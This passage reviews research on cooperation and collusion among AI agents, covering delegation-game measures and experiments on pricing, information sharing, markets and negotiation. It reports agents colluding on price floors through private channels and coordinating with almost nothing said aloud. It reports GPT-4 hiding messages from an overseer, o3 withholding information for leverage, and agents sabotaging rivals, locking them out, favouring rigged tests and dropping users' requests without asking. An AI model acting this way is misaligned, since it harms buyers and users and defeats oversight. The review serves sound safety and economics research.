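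In a simulated hospital system, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments often had too few options. When a coalition with the resource agent pursued its own reward, the whole system's regret stayed close to normal, at 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to between 0.16 and 0.3 when the coalition tried to damage the system even at its own expense. An auditor who watched only the whole system's regret could therefore miss a coalition that was taking more for itself.

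### Pricing agents

Pricing is the classic setting for collusion, and software already sets many prices. Hammond and colleagues describe research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, many of which began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude.

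Anthropic tested language-model agents in a pricing game (*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 2026). In each experiment, three to eight agents set prices. They all had the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximise its own profit.

In the standard version of this game, buyers choose the cheapest seller. In our market, if all the sellers charge 80, any of them can take nearly the whole profit of 3,600 by charging slightly less. The others then have reason to undercut that price, and this continues until the price reaches the cost of 20. If *n* sellers meet repeatedly, they can keep the price at 80 by threatening to return to 20 after any cut. Each seller then earns 3,600 ÷ *n* in every round if it stays at 80, but if it undercuts, it earns about 3,600 once and nothing afterwards. It stays at 80 if *δ* is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for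 eight. Collusion should therefore be harder in larger groups.

When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they used it to collude. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct way to communicate, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

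The explicit price floors are clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices are more ambiguous, because competition also drives sellers of identical goods toward the same price. Whether they indicate collusion depends on whether they stay well above cost. Anthropic describes the matching as collusion but doesn't report profits or the number of runs, so we can't judge how much buyers would have lost or how consistently the matching happened.

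The agents may also have matched prices partly because they reasoned alike, which Anthropic observed in several other experiments. That would make collusion hard to prevent by banning conversations. It could also make collusion hard to detect. In one environment that Rose and colleagues examined, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 episodes of collusion.

### Can agents learn to cooperate without learning to collude?

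Developers may not be able to improve agents' ability to cooperate without also improving their ability to collude. Secrecy seems the best candidate for a specifically collusive skill, but it may come with general ability. Hammond and colleagues report a 2024 study by Motwani and colleagues in which language models with no special training in hiding messages tried to hide them in harmless-looking text. GPT-2 showed no ability to do this, while GPT-4 got its messages past an overseer 26% of the time. Collusion also doesn't always require hidden messages, since sellers can follow prices on a public board.

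The other skills needed for collusion and cooperation overlap even more. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) says that stable collusion requires members to be able to detect cheating and credibly punish it. Two cars that take turns on the autobahn need the same abilities, as do players who contribute to a common pot only as long as everyone else does. An agent that couldn't monitor its partners or respond to a breach would be worse at both colluding and cooperating.

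Developers may have more success shaping what agents want. Suppose each rival seller values a unit of the buyers' surplus at *m* units of its own profit. The cartel then changes the seller's score by 200 − 1,400*m*, so a seller with *m* above 1/7 would refuse to join. The supplier and retailer would still cooperate, because their agreement also helps the buyers. Concern for buyers can therefore prevent the cartel but preserve the supplier and retailer's agreement, without making the agents any less able to cooperate.

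But agents that care only about buyers would make the wrong choice in both cases once there is smoke. They would reject the cartel, which would raise the total by 600, and accept the other agreement, which would lower it by 150. The separation works only if the agents consider everyone whose losses matter.

Rules can also allow some agreements and forbid others. A law can treat agreements between rivals, which usually raise prices, more strictly than agreements between suppliers and retailers, which often lower them. Market operators can also change the environment. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Cartea and colleagues that forcing sellers to choose from more widely spaced prices can obstruct collusion. Nakamura and colleagues reduced collusion by auditing the secret channel and checking agents' claims. These measures limit how agents can use their abilities without removing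 those abilities.

None of these experiments tested whether making agents better at legitimate cooperation also makes them collude more. Such a test would matter for AI safety because some methods for controlling AI systems depend on the systems not cooperating with each other. For example, when one system checks another's work, the developers want the checker to cooperate with them and not with the system it is checking.

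## When agents act for someone else

An AI system that checks another system's work acts for its developers, who are worse off if it does the job badly. A car that picks a route likewise acts for its passenger. Sourbut and colleagues model such cases as delegation games, in which delegates make all the choices and the results affect their principals. They call the delegates "agents", but here that word covers both delegates and principals.

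A delegation game has one list of outcomes and two sets of payoffs, one for what the delegates pursue and one for what the principals want. In the two-car game, the cars are the delegates. Sourbut and colleagues give them passengers with somewhat different tastes, the first of whom likes the scenery on the beachfront:

| | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cars take the autobahn** | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
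| **Only the first car takes the autobahn** | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| **Only the second car takes the autobahn** | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| **Both cars take the beachfront** | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

If the cars can flip a shared coin, their frontier is the line from (6, 2) to (2, 6), and each car gets more at a different end. The passengers' frontier is the single point (4, 6), because no other outcome gives either of them as much. The passengers could reach it by driving themselves, since the beachfront is never worse for the first passenger and the autobahn is never worse for the second. But the cars pursue their own payoffs, so both take the autobahn and the passengers get 2 and 3.

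If the cars cooperate by tossing a fair coin, they reach their own frontier at (4, 4). The passengers then average 3.5 and 4.5, which is better than before but still short of (4, 6). The coin toss eliminates all the waste measured by the cars' payoffs, but some remains when measured by the passengers' payoffs.

### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues distinguish what delegates want from how well they pursue it, and measure both for each delegate separately and for the group.

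Because utility scales are arbitrary, Sourbut and colleagues first standardise each utility function by subtracting a central value and dividing the result by its overall size. Two utility functions then have the same standard form only if they rank all outcomes and gambles the same way.

Let *vᵢ* be the standardised utility of delegate *i* and *Vᵢ* that of its principal. Their individual alignment is

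*IAᵢ* = 1 − ½‖*Vᵢ* − *vᵢ*‖,

where the bars stand for the size of the difference across all outcomes. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. In their worked example, Sourbut and colleagues use the midpoint of the payoffs as the central value and the largest remaining number as the size. The first car's payoffs run from 0 to 6, so we subtract 3 and divide by 3. Its passenger's run from 2 to 4, so we subtract 3 and divide by 1:

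| | Both on autobahn | Only first on autobahn | Only second on autobahn | Both on beachfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First car** | 0 | 1 | −1/3 | −1 |
| **First passenger** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Gap** | 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |

The largest gap is 4/3, so their alignment is 1 − ½ × 4/3 = 1/3. The second car and its passenger differ by at most 1/3, which gives an alignment of 5/6.

This measure of size keeps the arithmetic simple, but it can give preferences that aren't exact opposites a score of 0. With three outcomes, for example, the utilities (−1, 0, 1) are as far from (1, 1, −1) as from their true opposite, (1, 0, −1), so both pairs score 0. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues instead subtract the average payoff from each payoff and measure size as the square root of the sum of squares. Alignment is then 1 − √((1 − *ρ*)/2), where *ρ* is the correlation between the two sets of payoffs.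 The two cars score 0.24 and 0.90 by this formula. The scale is uneven, because a score of 0.9 requires a correlation of 0.98, while unrelated preferences score 0.29.

Sourbut and colleagues measure alignment over every outcome, including those the delegates would never choose. They argue that how a game turns out doesn't change how far the players' preferences agree. But a delegate could then score well by agreeing with its principal about thousands of unlikely outcomes, even if they disagree about the few likely ones.

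Individual capability is how well a delegate does by its own standards, given what the others do:

*ICᵢ* = (its payoff − its worst available payoff) ÷ (its best available payoff − its worst available payoff).

If the second car takes the autobahn, the first can get a payoff of 3 there or 2 on the beachfront. A faulty planner that picks the autobahn four times in five averages 2.8, so its capability is 0.8.

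Collective alignment compares each delegate with an imaginary one that wants whatever is best for the delegates as a group. Let *mᵢ* be the size by which we divided delegate *i*'s utility, and let *v̄* be the average of the standardised utilities, weighted by these sizes. Then

*CA* = 1 − Σ *mᵢ*‖*v̄* − *vᵢ*‖ ÷ Σ *mᵢ*.

Collective alignment (*CA*) equals 1 only if all the delegates have the same preferences. For the two cars, it is 1/3. Sourbut and colleagues prove that collective alignment limits the gap between the ideal welfare and the best attainable welfare. With the worked example's measure of size, the gap is at most the average *mᵢ* times 1 − *CA*. For the cars, this limit is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which equals the actual gap, 6 − 4.

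Collective capability is how far the delegates improve on the outcome they could fall into without cooperating. Let *B* be their best attainable average payoff, *N* their average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and *L* the lowest average that their individual mistakes could lead to. Delegates with collective capability *CC* get an average of at least

*L* + *CC* × (*B* − *N*).

If they make no mistakes, *L* equals *N*, and for the cars this is the earlier scale from 3 to 4.

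Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed, so we can infer little about how principals fare from how well their delegates cooperate. If the cars average 3.5, the passengers' average could be anywhere from 2.75 to 4.56. If delegates want something their principals don't, better cooperation may just help them collude against their principals.

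### Perfect control can still lose almost everything

Sourbut and colleagues prove that principals can lose nearly all the available value even when every delegate wants exactly what its principal wants and always makes its best response. This would happen in the earlier game where each agent gains 0.01 by grabbing. Two loyal delegates would both grab, because grabbing is best for each one's own principal. Making the delegates more loyal or rational can't prevent the loss, since they are already perfectly loyal and rational.

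Having nearly the same goals may not help either, as Sourbut and colleagues show with a traveller's dilemma that has many possible prices. Suppose the two sellers in the earlier version can choose any whole price up to 100, instead of up to 5. Their payoffs range from 0 to 101 but never differ from each other by more than 4, so the sellers nearly always prefer the same outcomes. Their collective alignment is above 0.9 by the measure used in the experiments. But each still gains by slightly undercutting the other, and in the only equilibrium they get 2 each when they could have had 100 each.

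### Mismatched weights

Suppose the loyal delegates also cooperate perfectly, so that they reach the highest average payoff available to them. The outcome is then guaranteed to be on the Pareto frontier for their principals, but it may not maximize the principals' total payoff. Loyal delegates rank outcomes as their principals do, so an outcome that was better for one principal and no worse for the rest would also be better for one delegate and no worse for the others. It would raise the delegates' average, which is impossible because that average is already the highest available.

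The total can fall short even when each passenger has the same preferences as their car. Suppose the second passenger's stakes are three times as large as the cars' bargain reflects, perhaps because that passenger is on the way to hospital and the car treats the trip like any other. The cars see (6, 2) and (2, 6) as equally good, because both add up to 8. For the passengers, these outcomes are worth (6, 6) and (2, 18), which add up to 12 and 20. If the cars choose the first, nobody can make one passenger better off without hurting the other, but the total is 8 lower than it could be. That total of 12 is the same as on the congested autobahn, where the passengers get 3 and 9.

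The weights match if the size of every principal's utility is the same multiple of its delegate's. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned, capable and cooperative delegates then reach the principals' best total. In this example, tripling the second car's payoffs would be enough. That car would always get the autobahn, but the first passenger would get 2 instead of 3 under congestion, and so would have reason to object. If the payoffs are in money, the second passenger could pay the first between 1 and 9 for the autobahn, and both would gain.

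Without payments, someone has to find out how large each passenger's stakes are. Asking them is risky because a passenger can gain by exaggerating. Suppose each car passes on its passenger's description and the cars maximise the sum of the reported payoffs. If both passengers are honest, the second gets the autobahn and the first gets a payoff of 2. If the first passenger instead claimed stakes four times as large as they are, he would get the autobahn and a payoff of 6.

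Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proves that the most any principal can gain by misdescribing itself to its delegate is the best result any description would produce, minus the result of an honest one. For the first passenger, this is 6 − 2 = 4. Honesty is optimal only when an honest description leads the delegate to the best action the principal could steer it to.

Weights stop mattering if all the delegates want the same thing, because one outcome is best for all of them. But loyal delegates inherit their principals' disagreements, so developers often can't make collective alignment perfect without making some delegates less loyal. For example, two cars that both wanted the highest total would have a collective alignment of 1, but by the worked example's measure of size, each car's individual alignment with a passenger who has the original payoffs would fall from 1 to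 1/3.

The passengers might not mind the low alignment, because they still get the best total if their stakes are equal and the cars take different roads. Principals can even gain by deliberately misaligning their delegates, as the two states did when they told their unarmed fleets to treat a clash as worth −10.

### A bound on the principals' loss

Sourbut and colleagues combine these failures in a single theorem about the principals' welfare regret, the gap between the best average payoff they could get and the one they do get. Let *n* be the number of principals, *Mᵢ* the size of principal *i*'s utility, and *rᵢ* = *Mᵢ* ÷ *mᵢ* the rate at which a delegate's payoffs convert into its principal's. The theorem says that the principals' welfare regret is at most

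(4*K*/*n*) Σ *Mᵢ*(1 − *IAᵢ*) + *r*[(*N* − *L*) + (1 − *CC*)(*B* − *N*)] + *R*.

The first term is the possible loss from misalignment, which is larger when principals with high stakes have badly aligned delegates. *K* is a constant that depends on how we measure size, and equals 1 for both methods above. The 4 comes from comparing two outcomes, the actual one and the one that is best for the principals. At each outcome, a principal's standardised utility can differ from its delegate's by up to 2*K*(1 − *IAᵢ*), so misalignment can distort the comparison by up to 4*K*(1 − *IAᵢ*).

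The second term is the loss from failed cooperation, converted into the principals' units at a common rate *r* that lies between the smallest and largest *rᵢ*. Part of it, *N* − *L*, comes from individual mistakes and can be large even if every mistake is small. Suppose two delegates can each do a job well, carelessly or badly, and both get 1 if both do it well. A delegate whose partner is careless gets 0.01 by doing the job well, 0.0099 by being careless and nothing by doing it badly. If both are careless, each gets 99% of the most they could get given the other's choice, so their individual capability is 0.99, but together they lose 99% of the value. Sourbut and colleagues expect small mistakes to do less damage than this in many games.

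The last term, *R*, is the loss from mismatched weights. It is the average, over all delegates, of *rᵢ* − *r* times what each delegate would gain if the group moved to the principals' best outcome. *R* is zero if all the rates are equal. If the delegates all have the same preferences, a suitable choice of *r* also makes it zero.

For the loyal cars whose second passenger has triple stakes, the rates are 1 and 3. There is no misalignment, and if we set *r* at 2, the other two terms are:

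| | Passengers' average | Failed cooperation | Mismatched weights | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both on the autobahn** | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Only first car on the autobahn** | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Fair coin** | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Only second car on the autobahn** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the terms add up to the passengers' actual regret, so the bound is tight. Moving from the first row to the second is a complete success for cooperation by the cars' measure, but for the passengers it only replaces one type of loss with another.

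The bound is much less useful when delegates are misaligned. For the passenger who likes scenery and the one who doesn't, the bound on regret is 3.67 when both cars take the autobahn. Their actual regret is 2.5, and even the worst outcome in the game would give them a regret of only 3.5. The theorem assumes that misalignment does as much harm as possible at both of the outcomes being compared, which rarely happens.

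### What the simulations measured

Sourbut and colleagues tested how these measures affect principals in randomly generated games. They varied one measure at a time and held the other three at 0.9. At each step, they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each, found the outcomes consistent with the delegates' capabilities, and averaged the principals' welfare over those outcomes.

Welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to small games being easy to coordinate in. Collective alignment limited how well the principals could do when everything else was nearly ideal. The same general pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes and with the other measures fixed at various levels from 0 to 1. The bounds were looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were low.

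These results illustrate the theorem, but they are weak evidence about real AI systems. The researchers generated payoffs to fit the chosen alignment scores and then selected outcomes to fit the chosen capabilities, so no system learned, negotiated or made mistakes. The comparison between alignment and capability also depends on their scales. Raising alignment from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the correlation between payoffs from 0.5 to 0.98, and there is no obvious reason to treat this as the same amount of progress as an equal rise in capability.

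In another 100,000 simulated games, the researchers varied how well the weights matched. When the weights were uneven, some principals' groups lost welfare even though their delegates were perfectly aligned and had no regret of their own.

The researchers also tried to estimate the four measures from limited observations, using 100 random games with up to 10,000 outcomes each. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. An observer can estimate alignment by comparing the payoffs of delegates and principals at whichever outcomes occur. Estimating capability requires knowing what the delegates could have achieved instead, which delegates with fixed abilities may never show. The observer also has to see them act both alone and together, since a group may coordinate well even if its members choose badly alone.

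Even then, the method gives only an upper limit on capability. For collective capability, the limit is the lowest welfare observed divided by the highest, provided that no payoff is negative. Suppose two cars with no collective capability usually congest the autobahn but sometimes happen to take different roads. Their average payoff is 3 on some journeys and 4 on others, so the limit is 3/4, although their true capability is 0. Like the price of anarchy, this limit depends on the arbitrary zero point of the utilities.

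### Where the model stops

Sourbut and colleagues assume that each principal has exactly one delegate and takes no action of its own. A navigation service that directs both cars doesn't fit this model, because it serves two passengers who may want different things. A passenger who can grab the wheel after losing the coin toss doesn't fit it either. A delegate may also have its own delegate, as when a personal assistant asks a booking program to arrange a trip. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) allows for such chains by tracing each delegate back to the party it ultimately acts for. It counts any gap between what the delegate optimises and that party's welfare as a loss from delegation.

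The model also has a fixed set of principals. If the delegates' choices affect how many principals there are, average and total welfare can rank outcomes differently, so using the average in the welfare function is no longer a neutral choice.

The four measures assume that we know everyone's utilities. Sourbut and colleagues relax this assumption by estimating the measures from samples, but they still assume that each observation includes the exact payoffs of every delegate and principal. In practice, an observer may see which road a car took and how long the trip lasted, but not what the trip was worth to the passenger. The researchers acknowledge that practical applications will need better ways to infer the measures from data.

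## How much attainable value AI agents capture

The random delegation games had exact payoffs but no real delegates. Experiments with language models can have real delegates as well as exact payoffs, because the designers set the payoffs and can work out the best attainable outcome before the agents start.

### Free help

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed nearly everything that could make cooperation difficult. Ten copies of one language model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Between them they hold 100 pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks, each of which requires four particular pieces and earns $10,000. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request pieces, send copies of their own and submit finished tasks as often as they like, at no cost. They are instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

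An agent neither gains nor loses by sending a piece, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. If one agent needs a piece and another withholds it, the value of the unfinished task is pure deadweight loss. Agents can also complete almost no tasks alone. If each starts with ten pieces, the chance that it already has all four for a given task is about 1 in 19,000. A group's share of the maximum value is therefore also its share of the possible gain from cooperating.

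The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. Agents request in one round and submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each should complete about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, because agents gradually collected pieces they could reuse. The language models fell well short of that:

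| Share of the 204 tasks completed | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| **o3-mini** | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| **o3** | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 6% | 30% | 14% |

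The last two columns come from a test meant to separate unwillingness from incompetence. With automatic requests, a program asks for every missing piece of information from the agents who hold it, and the agents only have to reply and submit. If the group still does badly, Yadav and colleagues infer that its members are withholding information. With automatic replies, a program truthfully answers every request, so a poor result suggests that agents aren't asking for what they need or aren't submitting finished work.

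o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini complete more than 90% of the tasks when a program replies for them, but less than 20% when they have to reply themselves, which suggests that they are able to cooperate but don't. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the opposite problem, since it shares readily but makes requests poorly.

The agents' written reasoning supports this diagnosis for o3. About 39% of its recorded thoughts mentioned withholding information, gaining leverage or putting its own tasks first, compared with none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the experiment had no market.

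Withholding is a less convincing explanation for o3-mini, which did much worse with automatic requests than without them. Its agents answered 77% of requests, and only 0.1% of their thoughts contained such language. But they submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had every piece, down from 95% without automation. Messages per completed task rose from 4 to 23, so the automatic requests may have overwhelmed the agents. Even o3 submitted fewer than half of the tasks it could have finished, which withholding doesn't explain.

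The researchers also tried three remedies. Spelling out the best policy in the instructions raised GPT-5-mini's total from 79 tasks to 157 and DeepSeek-R1's from 94 to 166. Paying the sender $1,000 for each piece raised o3's total from 34 to 100, while the explicit policy raised it only to 63. Hiding other agents' revenue, public notices and each agent's own earlier thoughts raised GPT-4.1-mini's total from 12 to 25, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 132 to 112, with a margin of error of 22.

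Yadav and colleagues conclude that explicit instructions help incompetent agents and bonuses help unwilling ones. GPT-5-mini is an exception, because it counts as unwilling by their test but gained more from the instructions than from the bonus, which raised it to 137. When all four pieces of a task come from other agents, the bonuses total $4,000, or 40% of the task's revenue. Somebody has to pay these bonuses, although they are a transfer and need not waste anything.

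Larger groups usually completed a smaller share of the tasks possible with perfect play, which is 400 tasks for twenty agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell from 79% with ten agents to 73% with twenty, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 65% to 51%. Twenty copies of DeepSeek-R1 completed no more tasks than ten did.

### Newer models and harder tasks

All eight models date from 2025. Anthropic tested newer Claude models in August 2026, and some of its experiments also required agents to combine what they knew. In one, four agents chose between two options, such as two people to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts, and together these showed that the other option was better.

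A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. The other models' groups would have done better to skip the discussion and all vote according to a single coin toss, which would be right half the time.

In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it by running programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500. An agent may improve its own chances by asking more often, but if all of them do, they clog the queue, much as Pigou's drivers clog the narrow road. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have handled, so the figures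 show severe congestion but not how much value the agents lost.

Anthropic emphasises that copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on defecting. This similarity can help when agents need to choose the same convention, but it is harmful when they need to take turns or divide up work. Groups of different models might overload a shared queue less often, but they might also find it harder to agree on how to share it.

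Working together didn't always help. Anthropic asked 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum to look for flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Separate agents, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The cooperating group found about three times as many flaws per token, but it could also search parts of the projects that the separate agents had been told to leave alone. When Anthropic counted only the parts both had searched, the two methods were about equally efficient.

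Cooperation was harder when agents depended on one another's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Agents proposed changes to shared code, and each change took effect only after the group merged it. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their changes, and the drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but both resolved few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

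The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because they kept to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work. But all the games were bad, so a high merge rate is not evidence that the agents captured much of the attainable value. Nobody knows how good a game the agents could have made, so we can't compare their games with an optimum.

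### Incompatible instructions

Anthropic also tested agents whose instructions happened to conflict. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials per model. Agents of every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

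Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their trials. Most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting the others out or with no settlement. Agents that reached a truce often recognised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions, apologised, repaired the damage and asked a person to decide.

At most one of the three agents could get the language it wanted, but all three could still gain by not fighting. In several trials, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave way. Such a contest can pick a winner without a fight, although one agent looked for tests that would appear neutral but favour its own language.

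The 98% is the share of trials that reached a truce, however much damage the agents did first, so it does not measure how much of the attainable value they captured. In some trials, Mythos agents locked the others out before making peace. When agents agreed to a contest, the losers abandoned what their users had asked for. Those users may well have preferred this to endless sabotage, but the agents did not ask them first.

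### Trading in a market

Market experiments can measure waste more directly, as a share of the largest possible surplus. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment with human traders that Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers value a good at between $0.75 and $3.25, in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers have costs in the same range. Each trader knows only its own value or cost. A computer picks traders at random, and the trader picked can improve on the best offer from its own side or accept the best offer from the other. The total surplus is largest, at $7.50 per round, when the buyers with the highest values trade with the sellers with the lowest costs.

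Struski and colleagues ran this market ten times with each of three models, and each run lasted five rounds. GPT-5.4 mini captured 79% of the surplus in the first round and 91% in the last. Gemini 3.1 Pro captured between 58% and 83%, and the full-sized GPT-5.4 captured between 36% and 67%.

GPT-5.4 did badly because its agents kept improving their offers by one cent at a time. They were slow to accept even profitable offers, and the round's 300 turns often ran out before they agreed to a trade. Each agent was trying to keep more of the surplus for itself, and as a result they missed trades that would have benefited both sides. More turns might have reduced this loss.

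The paper gives no comparable surplus figures for Smith's human traders, but their prices were much closer to the competitive price of $2. In the last round, people's prices typically deviated from it by 3.5%, compared with 11.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. Struski and colleagues point out that this makes collusion harder to identify. If agents that are not colluding also fail to reach the competitive price, high prices in an experiment such as Anthropic's pricing game are not enough to show collusion.

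The rules of trade can matter as much as the model. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, gave four models the same market under five sets of rules. Four buyers value a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome has three trades, worth 70 + 45 + 5 = 120. The agents captured the following shares of it:

| Rules | All models | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
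|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Central matching of sealed bids** | 89% | 92% | 98% | 64% | 100% |
| **Open offers, one turn each** | 72% | 80% | 89% | 81% | 35% |
| **Sellers post prices** | 67% | 68% | 75% | 55% | 68% |
| **Buyers post prices** | 66% | 68% | 86% | 51% | 60% |
| **Bargaining in random pairs** | 56% | 54% | 57% | 33% | 81% |

Gemini appears to trade perfectly under one set of rules and very poorly under another. Tewolde and colleagues likewise found that the same agents cooperated much more under some mechanisms than others. The rules also affected how buyers and sellers split the surplus. Buyers received 84% of it when sellers posted prices but only 14% when buyers did, because the side that posted prices usually made generous offers.

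The bottom row understates how well the agents bargained, because random pairing prevents some of the best trades. Each buyer has a one-in-four chance of meeting each seller. If every pair with something to gain made a deal, the average surplus would be 101.25, or 84% of 120. Gemini's 81% is therefore close to the most that random pairing allowed, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's 33% is still far below it. Private information lowers the attainable share further, as it did for Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyer and seller.

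### Shopping with too many options

In larger markets, agents also have to find someone to trade with. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer might want a certain dish from a restaurant with live music, and gets no value from a purchase unless it has both. The customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions and chooses an offer. In the best outcome, every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all of their requirements.

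Several models came close to the best possible total value for customers when the researchers gave them the three best matches. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a post about the same experiments, puts the best possible total at about 2,200. Claude Sonnet 4 reached about 1,800 with three search results but only about 600 with 100 results. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 44% over the same range, and GPT-4o lost only 4%.

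Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many they could see, and they tended to accept the first offer. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists led agents to contact more businesses that were unsuitable and then accept their early offers. Contacting more businesses was not enough to improve results, since Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted far more as its list grew and still did worse.

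Some of the customers' losses were transfers to restaurants rather than deadweight loss. When an agent overpays for a suitable meal, the restaurant gains the extra money, but when an agent buys an unsuitable one, the value of a suitable meal is lost. Bansal and colleagues count only the customers' welfare, so their figures don't separate transfers from deadweight loss.

### Negotiating a contract

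*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies negotiations in which a buyer and a seller decide how much to supply and for what payment, and only the buyer knows how much demand there is. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba carried out 9,840 of these negotiations. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the surplus attainable with full information, before counting the cost of delay.

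The agents took an average of about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. Liang and Xu calculate that this delay would destroy another 21% to 34% of the available surplus, depending on how quickly a deal loses value. They treat this as a stress test because a round between AI agents may take only seconds. The loss would be real if each round required a manager's approval or the goods were perishable.

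The buyer's share of the surplus varied widely by model provider. When copies of the same model negotiated with each other, buyers received an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A company that automates its purchasing therefore has reason to care which model it uses, even if the total surplus is the same with every model.

Agents did less well in *AgenticPay*, a set of 160 negotiation tasks involving shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flat rentals (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *From Chats to Markets*). The contracts have several terms. The price only divides the surplus, but other terms can increase it. For example, if each extra month on a lease is worth 30 to the landlord and the tenant values the lost flexibility at 10, each one adds 20 to the surplus. To find such gains, agents have to work out what the other side cares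 about.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored only 42.3 out of 100, and the average score was 5.7 points lower in larger markets than in those with one buyer and one seller. The score also rewards speed and gives disproportionate weight to high-value deals, so it isn't the percentage of surplus captured. Still, Liu and colleagues found that agents usually reached agreement but missed trades that would have made the contract more valuable.

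In a few settings, agents reach or nearly reach the Pareto frontier. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) compares negotiated contracts with a frontier calculated by listing every possible contract. In the settings without random events, several pairs of models agreed on contracts on or near the frontier. This method is practical only when there are few possible contracts and the agents' utilities are exact.

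Experiments with a known optimum leave out most of what makes real work hard, because someone has to be able to solve the problem before the agents do. For example, agents in the information-sharing game never have to judge which fact matters or whether a colleague's work is any good, so a high score doesn't mean they would manage a software project well. A low score is more informative, because real projects usually add difficulties, but clearer instructions may be enough to raise it, as they largely were for DeepSeek-R1.

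### Whether more capable agents cooperate better

Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between how well groups cooperated and their model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. But with only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the result doesn't rule out a strong relationship in either direction. A more capable model can do much worse, though, as o3 did compared with o3-mini.

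In Liang and Xu's study, the providers' strongest models captured 98.9% of the surplus and the weakest captured 91.0%, again before counting delay. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. In Anthropic's experiments, the newest models were generally better at pooling facts and making peace, but some were also quicker to use force. Anthropic concludes that the ability to carry out a task is separate from the disposition to cooperate.

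Much of this disagreement may come from differences in the kind of difficulty the agents faced. A more capable agent is better at calculating whether a contract is profitable or noticing that its own information is decisive. But it isn't necessarily more willing to give something up, and it may hold out longer for a better deal for itself. Liang and Xu's strongest models took 3.25 rounds to agree and their weakest took 2.75, so the strongest models' advantage would shrink if delay reduced the value of a deal.

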